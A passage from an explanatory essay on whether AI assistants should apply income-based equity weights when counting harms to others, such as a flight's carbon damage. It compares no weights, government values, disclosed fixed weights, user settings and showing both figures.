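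An equity weight could provoke the same reaction even if it worked as intended. At η = 1 and with incomes adjusted for prices, a $10 loss to someone with an average income in sub-Saharan Africa counts as much as a $180 loss to an average American. A newspaper could report that the assistant values Africans 18 times as much as Americans. The report would be wrong, because the weight applies to dollars, not lives, but the company would have to explain this to people who were already angry.

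### Ways to reduce the awkwardness

A company has several options, and they lead to very different charges for the half tonne of carbon dioxide in the flight example.

| Approach | Charge | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, using the EPA's 2023 figure | $95 | The company |
| Published German values | About €173 or €495 | The German government |
| Disclosed fixed weight, η = 1 | $300 | The company |
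| User setting | Whatever the user allows | The user, or the company through the default |
| Weighted and unweighted figures shown together | $95 and $300, for information | The user |

Leaving out distributional weights is the easiest option to explain, and the assistant wouldn't need to know anybody's income. It also avoids the accusation that the company is redistributing. However, the penalty would understate how much losses hurt poor people. Using the same values of quiet and time for rich and poor people would reduce this problem, but only for noise and delay.

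Using a government's published values lends the company's choice the government's legitimacy and makes it harder for the company to pick a number that suits it. But the company still has to choose which government's values to use. An assistant using German values could count up to €495 of damage for the same half tonne of emissions that American agencies would leave unpriced in most decisions. Following the user's government would respect national differences, though the damage is the same wherever the passenger lives. A newly elected government can also withdraw the values, as happened in the United States.

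If a company gives harms to poorer or distant people a fixed weight and discloses it, the assistant applies the same weight consistently and people can criticise it. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications of how their models should behave, but have little independent guidance for writing them. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* suggests asking whether publishing a behaviour would help outsiders evaluate the model and the company.

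An equity weight is easier to test than a promise to act with care because it is a number. If a company published an η of 1, testers could ask its assistant to route traffic down either a street where residents earn $25,000 or one where they earn $100,000, then vary the harm on each street. The assistant should switch streets when the richer residents' losses, in dollars, are four times the poorer residents'. If it switches at equal losses, it isn't applying the published weight. The main drawback of disclosure is that it gives opponents an exact number to attack. Disclosure also doesn't amount to consent if users never read the document.

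A user setting comes closer to consent. It could ask in plain language whether the assistant should ignore harm to others, count every dollar of harm equally, or give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. Arunasalam and colleagues likewise suggest that assistants ask about users' values and remember the answers, although the models they tested rarely asked anything. But most people may never open the setting, so the company's default would still apply to them. People who cause the most harm also have the most to gain from turning off the penalty for harming others.

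Showing both damage figures lets users see the company's judgment. The assistant might tell a user that flying is worth an estimated $150 to them and does about $95 of damage, or about $300 when adjusted for the victims' incomes. This openness seems to fit Anthropic's guidance that Claude should volunteer information a user would probably want and respect the user's right to reach their own conclusions. However, two uncertain figures can look more precise than they are, and a user who wants to fly can pick the smaller one.

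Most users would not want to answer such a question for every delivery or detour, so the assistant could ask only when the two figures lead to different choices and the amounts are large enough to matter. If flying is worth $80 to the user, the train is the better choice on both figures, and at $400 the flight is. The assistant needs to ask only if the value is between $95 and $300. For smaller decisions, or when the user has told the assistant to act alone, it needs a default. A modest, disclosed weight that the user can change seems the most defensible default, because it meets the consent objection about as well as using no weights and takes some account of what poor people lose.

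Someone who believes the victims have a right not to be harmed will still object, because a setting gives the user control over a loss that falls on other people, who can't change the setting. But a company that removed the user's choice would be imposing its own view of what strangers are owed, and those strangers have given it no clearer authority than they have given the user. A law could set a minimum penalty that neither the user nor the company could turn off, although the people harmed abroad would have no vote on that either.
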